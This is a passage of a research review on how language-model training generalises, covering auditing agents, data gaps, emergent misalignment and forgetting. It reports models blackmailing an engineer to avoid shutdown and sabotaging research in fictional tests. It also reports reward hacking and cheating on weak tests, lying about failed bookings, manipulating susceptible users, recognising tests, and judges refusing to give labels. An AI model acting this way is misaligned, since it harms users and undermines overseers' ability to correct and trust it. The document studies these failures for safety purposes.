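Petri's default scenarios largely concern high-stakes sabotage, so they suit only some of these behaviours. Results also depended on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into a model. The best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that learned the behaviour from written descriptions, but helped little with models that learned it from examples and then received the strongest training against confessing. A critic that finds easily discovered flaws in a test may therefore do much worse on real ones. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark's results don't include a false-alarm rate.

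Treutlein and colleagues did include clean models in their blind test, which covered their three saboteurs and two benign versions of Claude. Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts per audit. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one saboteur, but a researcher who read the most suspicious transcripts classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but averaging across thousands of them hid the evidence. Because the test had only three saboteurs, catching all of them is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 37%.

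### Implausible situations and shared blind spots

Jones and colleagues warn that a search can find behaviour too rare to matter. Training on such cases may also make the model worse at other tasks, as the adversarial questions usually did in the experiment by Kaushik and colleagues. A developer can limit this by weighting the critic's examples by their likely frequency and potential harm, and by checking performance on an audit sample after each update.

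A critic may also share the model's weaknesses, especially if both come from the same developer. If a certain accounting system is missing from both models' training data, the critic won't propose tasks that use it and the grader will miss mistakes. Lynch and colleagues found a different problem when they had judge models label whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. The other model had refused on ethical grounds in every transcript, so the right label was "non-compliant". The prompt explained that training would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar refusals. A judge could correctly identify the refusal and still give the wrong label.

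Five Claude judges gave the wrong label in 62% to 86% of cases, compared with 1% to 14% for four models from other companies. When the prompt instead attached the penalty to the opposite label, Claude Opus 4.8's error rate on the same transcripts fell from 74% to 3%. Petri's auditor was also vulnerable. When the researchers asked it to label the behaviour it had just tested, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong in all ten runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

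Using judges from several companies is an obvious precaution, but these results don't show that the other models are generally more reliable. The researchers chose transcripts about AI welfare and surveillance, on which Claude models tend to have strong views, and did not search as hard for subjects that would sway the other models. A stricter definition of compliance reduced Claude Mythos Preview's errors from 86% to 7%, but 76% of its responses then had no usable label, mostly because it declined to give one. Discarding those cases would create a new gap between the training data and real use.

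### Settings that the model recognises as artificial

A model may behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cassano says that Cursor's model can sometimes tell a simulated computer from a real one and then tries tricks that earn more reward in the simulation. The usual remedy is to make the simulation more realistic. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code to work with. They then showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and asked it to pick out the audit. If the two were indistinguishable, the judge would be wrong half the time.

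In tasks that tempt a coding agent to cheat on an impossible test, the judge was wrong 4.6% of the time with Petri's standard set-up and 32.8% of the time with the real materials. In a scenario about shutting the model down, the judge was almost never wrong, even with real materials. A more detailed and realistic scenario raised its error rate to 15.0%, and adding the materials raised it to 19.3%. Some situations look like tests because they are unusual, however good the details. The judge also sometimes mistook real conversations, particularly harmful ones, for tests.

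Greater realism did not significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the coding tasks. But Lynch and colleagues cite another experiment on the same model, in which suppressing its internal signs of recognising a test raised its rate of blackmail in an earlier scenario from 0% to about 7%. A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so checking for mentions is not enough. A developer can instead compare behaviour in more and less realistic versions of the same task, and compare the results with audited traffic where similar tasks occur.

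### When the search finds nothing

A critic that finds 58% of flaws on average may find the same ones every time, in which case running it again adds little and using a different critic can help more. In AuditBench, the investigator with ordinary chat identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but excessive deference to users in only 17. With Petri's transcripts, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 attempts and the deference in 41.

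Using two critics also gives a rough estimate of how many gaps neither has found. If one finds 20 gaps, the other finds 15 and 10 appear on both lists, the standard capture–recapture estimate is 20 × 15 / 10, or 30 gaps in all. Together the critics have found 25, which leaves about 5. The estimate assumes that they search independently. If both overlook the same kinds of gap, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

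The debate safety case discussed earlier depends on a similar search. Buhl and colleagues need evidence that a model is not avoiding high-reward strategies to keep training from reinforcing them. One of their proposals is to keep training the opposing debater while the model stays fixed. If the stronger opponent cannot reduce the model's reward much, the model was probably not avoiding better strategies. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to obtain robust guarantees of this kind.

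## How models behave where training data are missing

A developer who finds a region missing from the training data still doesn't know how the model behaves there. Researchers have trained models on part of a distribution, tested them on the rest, and found three outcomes. The trained behaviour may carry over to the missing region, the model may fall back on what it learned before, or it may learn to behave differently depending on cues in its input, such as whether a person is taking part.

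Suppose a coding assistant learns to back up a database before changing it, but only from sessions that an engineer is watching. If it also makes more backups in overnight runs, the behaviour has carried over. If the overnight rate hasn't changed, it has fallen back on its earlier habits. If it makes more overnight backups only when the prompt says someone is watching, it has learned to respond to that cue. To tell these outcomes apart, the developer needs the overnight backup rate from before training and pairs of tasks that differ only in the cue.

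### The gap in Claude 4's safety training

In tests with fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates the cause. Nearly all of these models' safety training was chat without tools, whereas in the tests the model worked as an agent that read a company's emails and decided what to do.

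The researchers considered three explanations. The safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by mistake. Training for other skills might have had a harmful side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, where the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses huge amounts of text. That text includes science fiction about AIs that turn on people, so the model may have treated the test as the opening of such a story. Kutasov and colleagues now think the gap was largely responsible.

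In a test that offered a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a random name than when it used the name Claude, though the rate was high in both cases. This suggests that safety training had shaped the character called Claude more than the model's general idea of how an AI behaves.

The researchers also changed what the model would fall back on. They started with a model that had only been pretrained, then trained it on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs, followed by ordinary chats. The stories were not specifically about blackmail, but the model misbehaved significantly less than one trained on the chats alone.

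Finally, Kutasov and colleagues gave four versions of a smaller model further reinforcement learning on tasks that target harmlessness. Even the version with no special preparation improved, though it should have got worse if the safety training had been rewarding misconduct. They count this as evidence against both rival explanations, but it is weak evidence about side effects of training other skills, because the tasks did not cover coding or other abilities.

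### What each remedy achieved

The main comparison used three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misconduct after further training on different examples.

| Further training | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
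| The same, with better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers tried to reduce misconduct by training the model on situations like those in the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of these situations, then trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model behaved well. Although every transcript showed the right choice in a very similar situation, misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

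To improve the reasoning in the example responses, the researchers gave the model extra instructions while it wrote them, for example telling it that it was deeply opposed to deception. They removed the instructions before training. The responses now discussed the model's values instead of simply ignoring the unethical option, and training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much data reduced it to about 1%.

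In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma. For instance, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defences should be able to act without human approval. These conversations look much less like the tests, but with one twenty-eighth of the data they worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples. The paper's introduction gives the resulting rate as zero, while its detailed results imply about 1%.

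The quality of the answers mattered most. Claude had rewritten each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Training on similar conversations without this rewriting left misconduct at 19%, little better than no further training. In a separate experiment that started from a pretrained model, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, reducing blackmail from 65% to 19%.

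The researchers' most direct attempt to fill the supposed gap was to add tools to chat data. They took chats in which a user makes a harmful request and added tool definitions and more varied system prompts, without changing the request. The model never needed the tools, and a person was always present. Results on the agentic tests improved slightly faster during training, a gain the researchers call "small but significant". Making chats look more like agentic work helped less than improving the reasoning in ordinary chats. Claude 4's safety data seem to have lacked good explanations as well as agentic situations.

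Training on examples that resemble a test also makes the test a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. A developer who fills a gap with copies of the failures a critic found could be misled in the same way. Keeping some kinds of failure out of training entirely, and testing on those, would reduce the risk.

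### Safety training that fixed only chat

In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned reward hacking in a realistic training pipeline and had begun to misbehave in other ways too. They gave these models safety training on chat-like prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misbehaviour disappeared from chat-like tests but up to 70% of it remained in agentic ones, so a developer who tested only chat would have missed it. For example, a model that misbehaved in 10% of agentic tasks before the safety training might still do so in 7% afterwards.

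The habit that survived came from reinforcement learning, not from old stories about AI. Online training could leave similar habits if a model learns something harmful in one update and later corrections come only from chats.

Chat and agentic tasks differ in many ways, so MacDiarmid's comparison can't show which difference the models responded to. Dubiński and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed a cue in the system prompt. Training on insecure code alone can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions, so they trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When the code made up 90% of the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. The rate was 25% when the system prompt asked for the answer as Python text. With that prompt, the rate was still 22% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

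The cue can be an everyday topic. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was normal recipes for other dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A safety test could miss this behavior, because few developers would think to include fishing trips.

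Further training on good conversations removed most of the misalignment. After 10,000 of these conversations, a model first trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, still about ten times its rate without the prompt. Most of the misaligned answers were to two of the eight test questions.

These experiments used small runs of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written examples. Training on responses the model wrote itself, called on-policy data, may make the problem less severe. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, then repeated the training instruction when asking about other subjects. The model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training examples, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. On-policy data did not reliably help every model they tried.

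### Manipulation aimed at a few users

A model can also learn to treat different users differently. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated a simple form of online training in which other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

In one setting, users told the chatbot about harmful urges, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise the 2% from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them. It learned to do this even when the descriptions did not call them gullible. If it encouraged half of these users, its overall rate of harmful replies would be just 1%.

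Here the training data included the susceptible users, and their feedback taught the model the harmful behaviour. The gap was in the safety data that the researchers added as a remedy, which came from general collections of harmless conversations. This safety data did little to reduce the manipulation, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which made the model look safer than it was for susceptible users.

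Filtering helped more, but sometimes replaced one harmful behaviour with another. In a second setting, a booking tool failed and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When an automated judge filtered conversations with harmful behaviour out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead, a subtler behaviour that the judge was worse at recognising.

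The experiment shows that training on feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with real people. Most tests used a model with 8 billion parameters, although similar harms appeared in models of up to 27 billion. In concurrent work, Wen and colleagues found that human feedback can teach models to persuade evaluators of wrong answers. In 2025, the GPT-4o update and Meta's experiment with hearts showed real users rewarding flattery and needless goodbyes. Neither account establishes whether the model singled out susceptible users. A developer could check for this by grading conversations separately for groups such as people who ask for advice in a crisis.

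### When trained behaviour carries over

Training on user conversations doesn't always make a model worse at other work. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* trained several open models on WildChat conversations, in which the replies came from older OpenAI models. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, with two training sets of about 14,000 conversations each. The curated set favours conversations in which users react to the model's answers, and the random set is an unfiltered sample.

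| Test | Before | Curated set | Random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following precise instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Academic knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The model improved on every test when trained on the curated set. With the random set, it lost 0.6 points on hard maths and coding, and its knowledge score barely changed. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, lost 1.2 points on the hard prompts even with the curated set, but gained 8.2 on general requests. Despite these small losses, the result is good evidence that training on ordinary user conversations need not damage other abilities.

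The new training method probably mattered, because it changes the model little when the user's next message has nothing to do with the previous answer. Training Qwen3-4B simply to imitate the replies in the curated set lowered its knowledge score from 58.1 to 51.2, whereas the new method left it at 58.0. Part of that difference comes from the poor quality of some older replies, which imitation copies and the new method can correct.

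The WildChat results don't contradict the Anthropic findings. The WildChat tests measured ability after training on a fixed set of conversations, not conduct in agentic work. Claude 4 was a capable agent, and its gap was in what it was willing to do.

Behaviour that is acceptable in the training data can also carry over to situations where it is wrong. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on acceptable advice, such as telling scientists to keep and share their research data. The models became more likely to recommend keeping or sharing app users' private data. Across the four models, the rate of misaligned answers to such privacy questions rose from 0.2–2.4% to 12–31%. In a similar experiment, training on the selection of farm animals by sex made the models more likely to discriminate between men and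 women.

The invented coding assistant could make the same kind of mistake. If it trained mainly on test databases, where deleting a table does no harm, it might also delete a table of a bank's live records. Checking the training examples one by one would reveal nothing wrong, because each deletion was appropriate in the test database.

General safety data did not reliably prevent the privacy failures, even when safety examples outnumbered research-data examples four to one. But about 50 examples of good answers to privacy questions, added to 1,000 research-data examples, brought the failures down to roughly their original rate. Showing the model a few good answers in its prompt also helped. A general instruction to pay attention to context had mixed results and sometimes made matters worse.

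The researchers traced the failures to the model's internal representations, the numbers it computes as it reads a question. Questions about research data and questions about app users' data had similar representations, so training shifted both in similar ways. When the researchers reduced this similarity during training, the models usually gave fewer bad answers and still learned most of the intended behaviour.

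Bakman and colleagues designed the pairs of situations to be easy to confuse, so their rates don't measure how common the problem is. But they also found a smaller-scale example in existing data. Training on 391 ordinary questions about choosing between options, such as which vehicles can't get a flat tyre, led to more unfair judgements about groups of people than training on 391 random questions from the same collection.

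### The coverage of a lie detector

A developer might use an automated detector to keep bad behaviour out of training, but the detector is also trained on data. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that looks for signs of lying in a model's internal activity. A cheap labeller, who may believe a plausible lie, judges most responses. If the detector flags a response, an expensive and more reliable labeller judges it instead. The model then trains on these judgements.

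The method worked better on larger models. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, undetected lies made up 34% of responses from a trained model with 1 billion parameters and 14% from one with 405 billion. These figures can be far above 1% because training may favour the kinds of lie that the detector misses.

But the detector needed training data similar to the conversations it would classify. The next table shows the share of honest responses the detector wrongly flagged when set to catch 90% of lies.

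| Detector's training data | Llama, 70 billion parameters | Qwen, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of conversation | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Other collections of true and false statements | 3.7% to 14% | 43% to 67% |

Out of 10,000 honest Llama responses, the expensive labeller would have to review 30 in the matched case and as many as 1,400 in the mismatched ones. For Qwen, the number would rise from 190 to as many as 6,700, which would defeat the purpose of the detector.

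The detector also did badly when it was trained on text from other models but used on the model's own responses. At high settings, it then flagged more than half of the honest responses from an 8-billion-parameter model. Hollinsworth and colleagues advise developers to match the detector's training data to the fine-tuning data. In online training, the traffic and the model's responses keep changing, so the developer would also have to keep checking and updating the detector.

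A simpler version of the method rejects every flagged response without a second check. It worked about as well as the full method when false alarms were rare. In unfamiliar kinds of conversation, however, it could penalise many honest responses and teach the model to avoid them. The detector may also miss more lies there than the developer expects. The researchers measured its detection rate with labelled lies from the target conversations, which a developer may not have for a new kind of work.

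### The proposal to broaden training data

An online essay, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, proposes training models on important decisions before those decisions arise in real use. In one example, a user argues that the model should help copy its own parameters out of its developer's control. In another, a persuasive argument leads the model to question the goal in its instructions. The essay also recommends varying details that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the setting and the length of the conversation.

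It compares this to teaching a network to recognise forks. If the training images show forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork lies between familiar examples, and a six-tined fork differs from them in only one respect that matters. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table differs in several. Adding examples can fill such gaps, but the developer has to know which features to vary.

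A commenter objected that nobody knows what the equivalent of tines is for a language model, and that text can vary in so many ways that covering even slightly more of them might require vastly more data. The essay's author replied that they didn't know the relevant dimensions either, and doubted that anyone did. They thought models represent abstract qualities such as honesty, but that training might teach something narrower, such as being honest only when someone can check.

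The experiments with context cues support the commenter's worry about finding the right dimensions. A developer might guess that tool use matters, but probably wouldn't guess that fishing trips do. The privacy experiment also supports this worry, because a few relevant examples worked where thousands of general ones did not, and the researchers already knew which situation was missing. Their finding about internal representations might help developers find missing situations. A developer could look for requests that the model represents much like its training examples but that call for different behaviour, and ask a critic to test those.

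The Anthropic results are more encouraging. Three million tokens of advice did as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the tests, so a developer may not have to fill every part of a gap. Good explanations may apply to situations that no example covers, which could be why the advice helped while general safety data failed in the privacy experiment, but the models and data also differed. Researchers could test this directly by adding explanations to the examples about research data, such as why scientists should share their results but an app should protect its users, and then repeating the privacy questions.

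Another commenter argued that Anthropic had already tried this kind of broadening with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the model became better at recognising tests. The essay's author agreed that the attempt seemed to have backfired and suggested using more varied contexts. Training on advice to users is a promising alternative because it can teach the same principles through examples that don't resemble the tests.

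The essay warns that a small amount of alignment training may not last if most other training rewards the opposite. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived further reinforcement learning, but this further training also targeted harmlessness. Their experiment therefore does not show whether the improvements would survive months of updates that reward accepted edits or satisfied users.

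## Training models on parts of the distribution

Most of the gaps described so far were accidental or made for an experiment. Developers also create gaps on purpose when they divide a model's work into parts and train the model, or a copy of it, on only one part.

### Copies, adapters and instructions

The most direct way to specialise is to train a separate copy of the whole model for each organisation or type of work. This avoids conflicting rewards. For example, two banks may have opposite conventions for naming tables, and a single model that learns from both will be rewarded inconsistently unless the request shows which bank it came from. Jackson and colleagues write that Cursor is exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations or types of work, but they don't say whether each would get its own copy.

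Instead of training a separate model for each part of the distribution, a developer can train an adapter, which is a small set of extra parameters, and leave the shared model unchanged. LoRA, a common kind of adapter, adds the product of two thin matrices to a large matrix of parameters. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a LoRA adapter of rank 32 has about 262,000 parameters, or 1.6% of the matrix's 16.8 million. A developer can store hundreds of adapters, switch between them from one request to the next, and remove one that causes problems. Flynn chose adapters for COMPASS because a full model per language would take much more memory.

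A developer can also keep a single set of parameters and reward the model differently under different instructions. A chat product might offer a playful personality and a formal one, each with its own system prompt and reward. This takes no extra storage, and what the model learns under one instruction can help it under the others, though bad habits can carry over too.

Specialisation gives a rare region more influence on training. In a batch of 1,000 records from the invented coding assistant, about 32 are database migrations, while a migration specialist trains only on migrations. But specialisation doesn't produce more records. The pipeline keeps 180 migrations out of every 10,000 sessions, so collecting a batch of 1,000 migrations takes about 56,000 sessions, compared with 1,800 for a mixed batch. The specialist would carry out about 5,000 migrations between updates, and the single model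 about 160. Smaller batches would shorten the wait but make each update noisier.

The specialist is also easier to audit. A random sample of 1,000 sessions from its traffic contains 1,000 migrations instead of 90, and the graders need to understand only databases. This advantage depends on the specialist receiving only migrations and on its training having no effect elsewhere.

### OpenAI's goblins

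OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how a habit of using metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures spread beyond the small part of ChatGPT's traffic where training had rewarded it. Users could choose a personality called Nerdy, defined in the system prompt as a playful and enthusiastic mentor. OpenAI trained its models for this personality with a separate reward, which turned out to favour these metaphors.

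The first clear sign came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few mentions of goblins asked for the word to be included in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't look alarming at the time.

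The words became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where they occurred. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Per response, the word was about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it. If the model had picked up the word from an internet trend, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to give outputs with those words higher scores in 76.2% of the data sets in the audit.

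This explained why the model mentioned goblins with the Nerdy prompt, but a third of the mentions came from responses without it. OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt, and found that their frequency rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases. As a made-up example, if mentions rose from 1% to 3% of responses with the prompt, they would have risen from about 0.01% to 0.03% without it.

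Training on the model's own outputs created a feedback loop. The reward made creature words more common in outputs, some of those outputs became examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned model used the words more readily. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many uses of "goblin" and "gremlin", along with "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon", though most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

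OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never launched with Nerdy, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

There is strong evidence that the Nerdy reward was a source of the habit. It is less clear how much of the spread came from shared parameters and how much from reused outputs, because OpenAI reports no model that had one without the other. This habit was unusually easy to trace, since anyone can search for the word "goblin". If a model learned to skip backups in one type of work and that habit spread, the developer would have to grade the model's scripts to notice.

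### When a habit stays in its context

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of spread under controlled conditions in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned two small models to mention goblins, flatter users, exploit weak tests or reason briefly. Each run trained one behaviour under one of 15 system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models. They measured how much more often each model showed its trained behaviour under its training prompt than under other prompts. A gap near zero means the behaviour spread almost fully to the other prompts.

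Goblin behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely to other prompts, while goblin behaviour learned under some of the more unusual prompts mostly stayed confined to them. Zhao and colleagues could partly predict this before training. They averaged each model's internal activity over 10,000 web texts, once with each system prompt and once with none. The further a prompt's average was from the average with no prompt, the less the behaviour learned under it spread, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. Their explanation is that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every prompt, and that training under an ordinary prompt changes this character.

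Earlier training also affects how far a behavior spreads. When a model had first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt, the flattery it later learned under other prompts spread further, and the average gap fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

One of the training prompts described a playful mentor, much like Nerdy. The model's habit of mentioning goblins, learned under that prompt, stayed largely confined to it, with a gap of 61.9 points. This suggests that repeated training and reused outputs contributed to the spread at OpenAI, although Zhao and colleagues taught the habit with written examples instead of a reward.

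They also found that they could confine a behaviour by penalising any change in the model's responses when there is no system prompt. They tested this method with reinforcement learning on programming problems, using a grader that accepted any test function the model wrote for itself, even an empty one. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Problems solved | Cheating under the training prompt | Cheating under a prompt that forbids it |
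|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| With a penalty for change under the training prompt | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |
| With a penalty for change under no prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

Both penalties stopped the cheating, but the usual one also removed most of the gain in problems solved. These scores varied by several points between runs, so the difference between 44.2% and 45.4% means little. The new penalty works even if nobody knows what the cheat is, which would be useful in online training. But it ties the model's default behaviour to that of an earlier version. To improve that behaviour too, a developer would have to replace the earlier version periodically, and each replacement would allow some drift.

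### Emergent misalignment

A goblin is harmless, but worse behaviour can spread too. Some models trained on insecure code misbehaved on unrelated questions. The researchers who first reported this effect, in February 2025, called it emergent misalignment. The journal version is *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026).

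Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. It also gave misaligned answers to a selected set of ordinary questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% before training. For example, it advised a user who was tired of her husband to consider hiring a hitman. For GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

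Several similar kinds of training did not have this effect. Models trained on secure code stayed aligned, and models trained to comply with harmful requests did so but showed no comparable change elsewhere. Training on the flawed code also seemed safe if the user in the examples had asked for it, say for a lesson on security. Betley and colleagues infer that the effect depends on the intent the examples imply. Dubiński and colleagues later weakened the finding about requested code by showing that GPT-4.1, trained on such code, did misbehave when a question mentioned educational purposes.

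Other data have the same effect. Betley and colleagues used number sequences written by a model that had been told to be evil, and these often contained numbers such as 666. They also cite work in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports tips raised misalignment to as much as 40%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a rise from 0% to 40.7% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on risky financial data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers the partial explanation that a model can learn just the narrow task, but behaving badly in general is a more stable and efficient solution. Experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the effect.

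Later work found the effect less widespread than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original eight questions were chosen for their interesting answers, and that the rate of misaligned answers on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6%. They repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models, training each with two random seeds. Only the two largest chat models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned with both seeds. Three more became misaligned with only one.

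Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open models on 13 data sets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. They expressed each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The average change ranged from 0.565 for a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model to 0.001 for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, with no clear relation to size. The Qwen result may be near zero because the model's unusual design let the adapter change only part of the network. Their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so they could not test whether insecure code affects mainly very large models, but they showed that other data can have large effects on much smaller ones.

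They also found that one overall rate can miss large changes in specific behaviours. Averaged over the models, training on insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 and training on wrong mathematics raised deception by 0.31, yet the misalignment rate on the original eight questions stayed at 0.00 in both cases. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

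Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early helps avoid misalignment. Betley and colleagues saw misalignment appear in a 32-billion-parameter model while its coding skill was still improving, and concluded that stopping early was not a simple fix. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the last checkpoint without misalignment had, on average, 93% of the final coding skill, though in one case it had only 75%. Online training has no natural end, so if flawed records keep arriving after the model has mastered its task, training continues through the stage at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment emerge.

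It is also unclear how well the misalignment can be repaired. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once, but that differences in response length largely explained this. When response lengths were equalised, models could go back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

A real specialist model would not train on purely harmful data, but its data could include some insecure code. This could happen if engineers accept migration scripts that work but leave the customer table readable by everyone, and the pipeline records each one as a success. In Dubiński and colleagues' tests with coding prompts, models gave misaligned answers when as little as 5% of the training mixture was insecure code. A migration specialist would receive such prompts more often than a general assistant because nearly all its requests involve code.

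Adapters do not prevent the problem. Schreiber and Goldstein trained adapters of rank 32, and Betley and colleagues cite a study in which an adapter of rank 1 was enough to cause it. Leaving the shared model unchanged protects users whose requests don't go through the adapter, but the adapter can still change answers on any subject for users whose requests do.

### Forgetting

Training on one kind of work can also erode skills the model already had. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a small language model mathematics, science questions or tool use. Supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but weakened old ones. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers reached similar scores on the new task and barely changed the old skills.

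To find out why, they trained a network to tell even numbers from odd ones in images of handwritten digits. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number. If the network already labels a four as "4", reinforcement learning can leave it almost unchanged. Supervised training might instead teach it to label every even number "0", which is also correct but requires a much larger change. They measured the change on the new task with the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability. The size of the change predicted forgetting very well here (R² of 0.96) and fairly well in language models (0.71). When they chose the supervised labels that required the least change, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

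*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, and attributed it to on-policy data. Its tests of old skills included two safety benchmarks. Supervised training on examples the model had written before training began was not enough to prevent forgetting, but forgetting fell substantially when the model rewrote the examples at the start of each pass through the data. A developer who retrains every few hours on fresh traffic should get much of this benefit.

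However, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that earlier tests of forgetting were too easy. Some used data sets released years before the model, which it might have seen in pretraining, and one used a single kind of puzzle. The team used reinforcement learning to train image-reading models on five recent tasks in turn, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts, and the models did forget.

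In their account, training usually limits the wrong quantity. It penalises change on the current task, whereas forgetting depends on change on the old one. If B is the largest possible difference in reward between two answers, H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens, and D is the average KL divergence per token on the old task, the average reward on that task changes by at most

B√(HD/2).

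For answers of 1,000 tokens that are either right or wrong, the success rate can fall by at most 7 percentage points if D is 0.00001, but by up to 71 if D is 0.001. A developer training a migration specialist would therefore need to measure D on edits to protect the model's skill at edits. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that their penalty worked best when applied outside the training prompt. For cases where the old data are no longer available, Luo and colleagues suggest penalising changes to the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks, which reduced forgetting in their tests.

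If a model is trained and used only for migrations, it can lose the ability to edit web pages without harm. But it still needs the general skills that migrations only occasionally require, such as refusing to copy customer records to a private account.

### Sending requests to the right specialist

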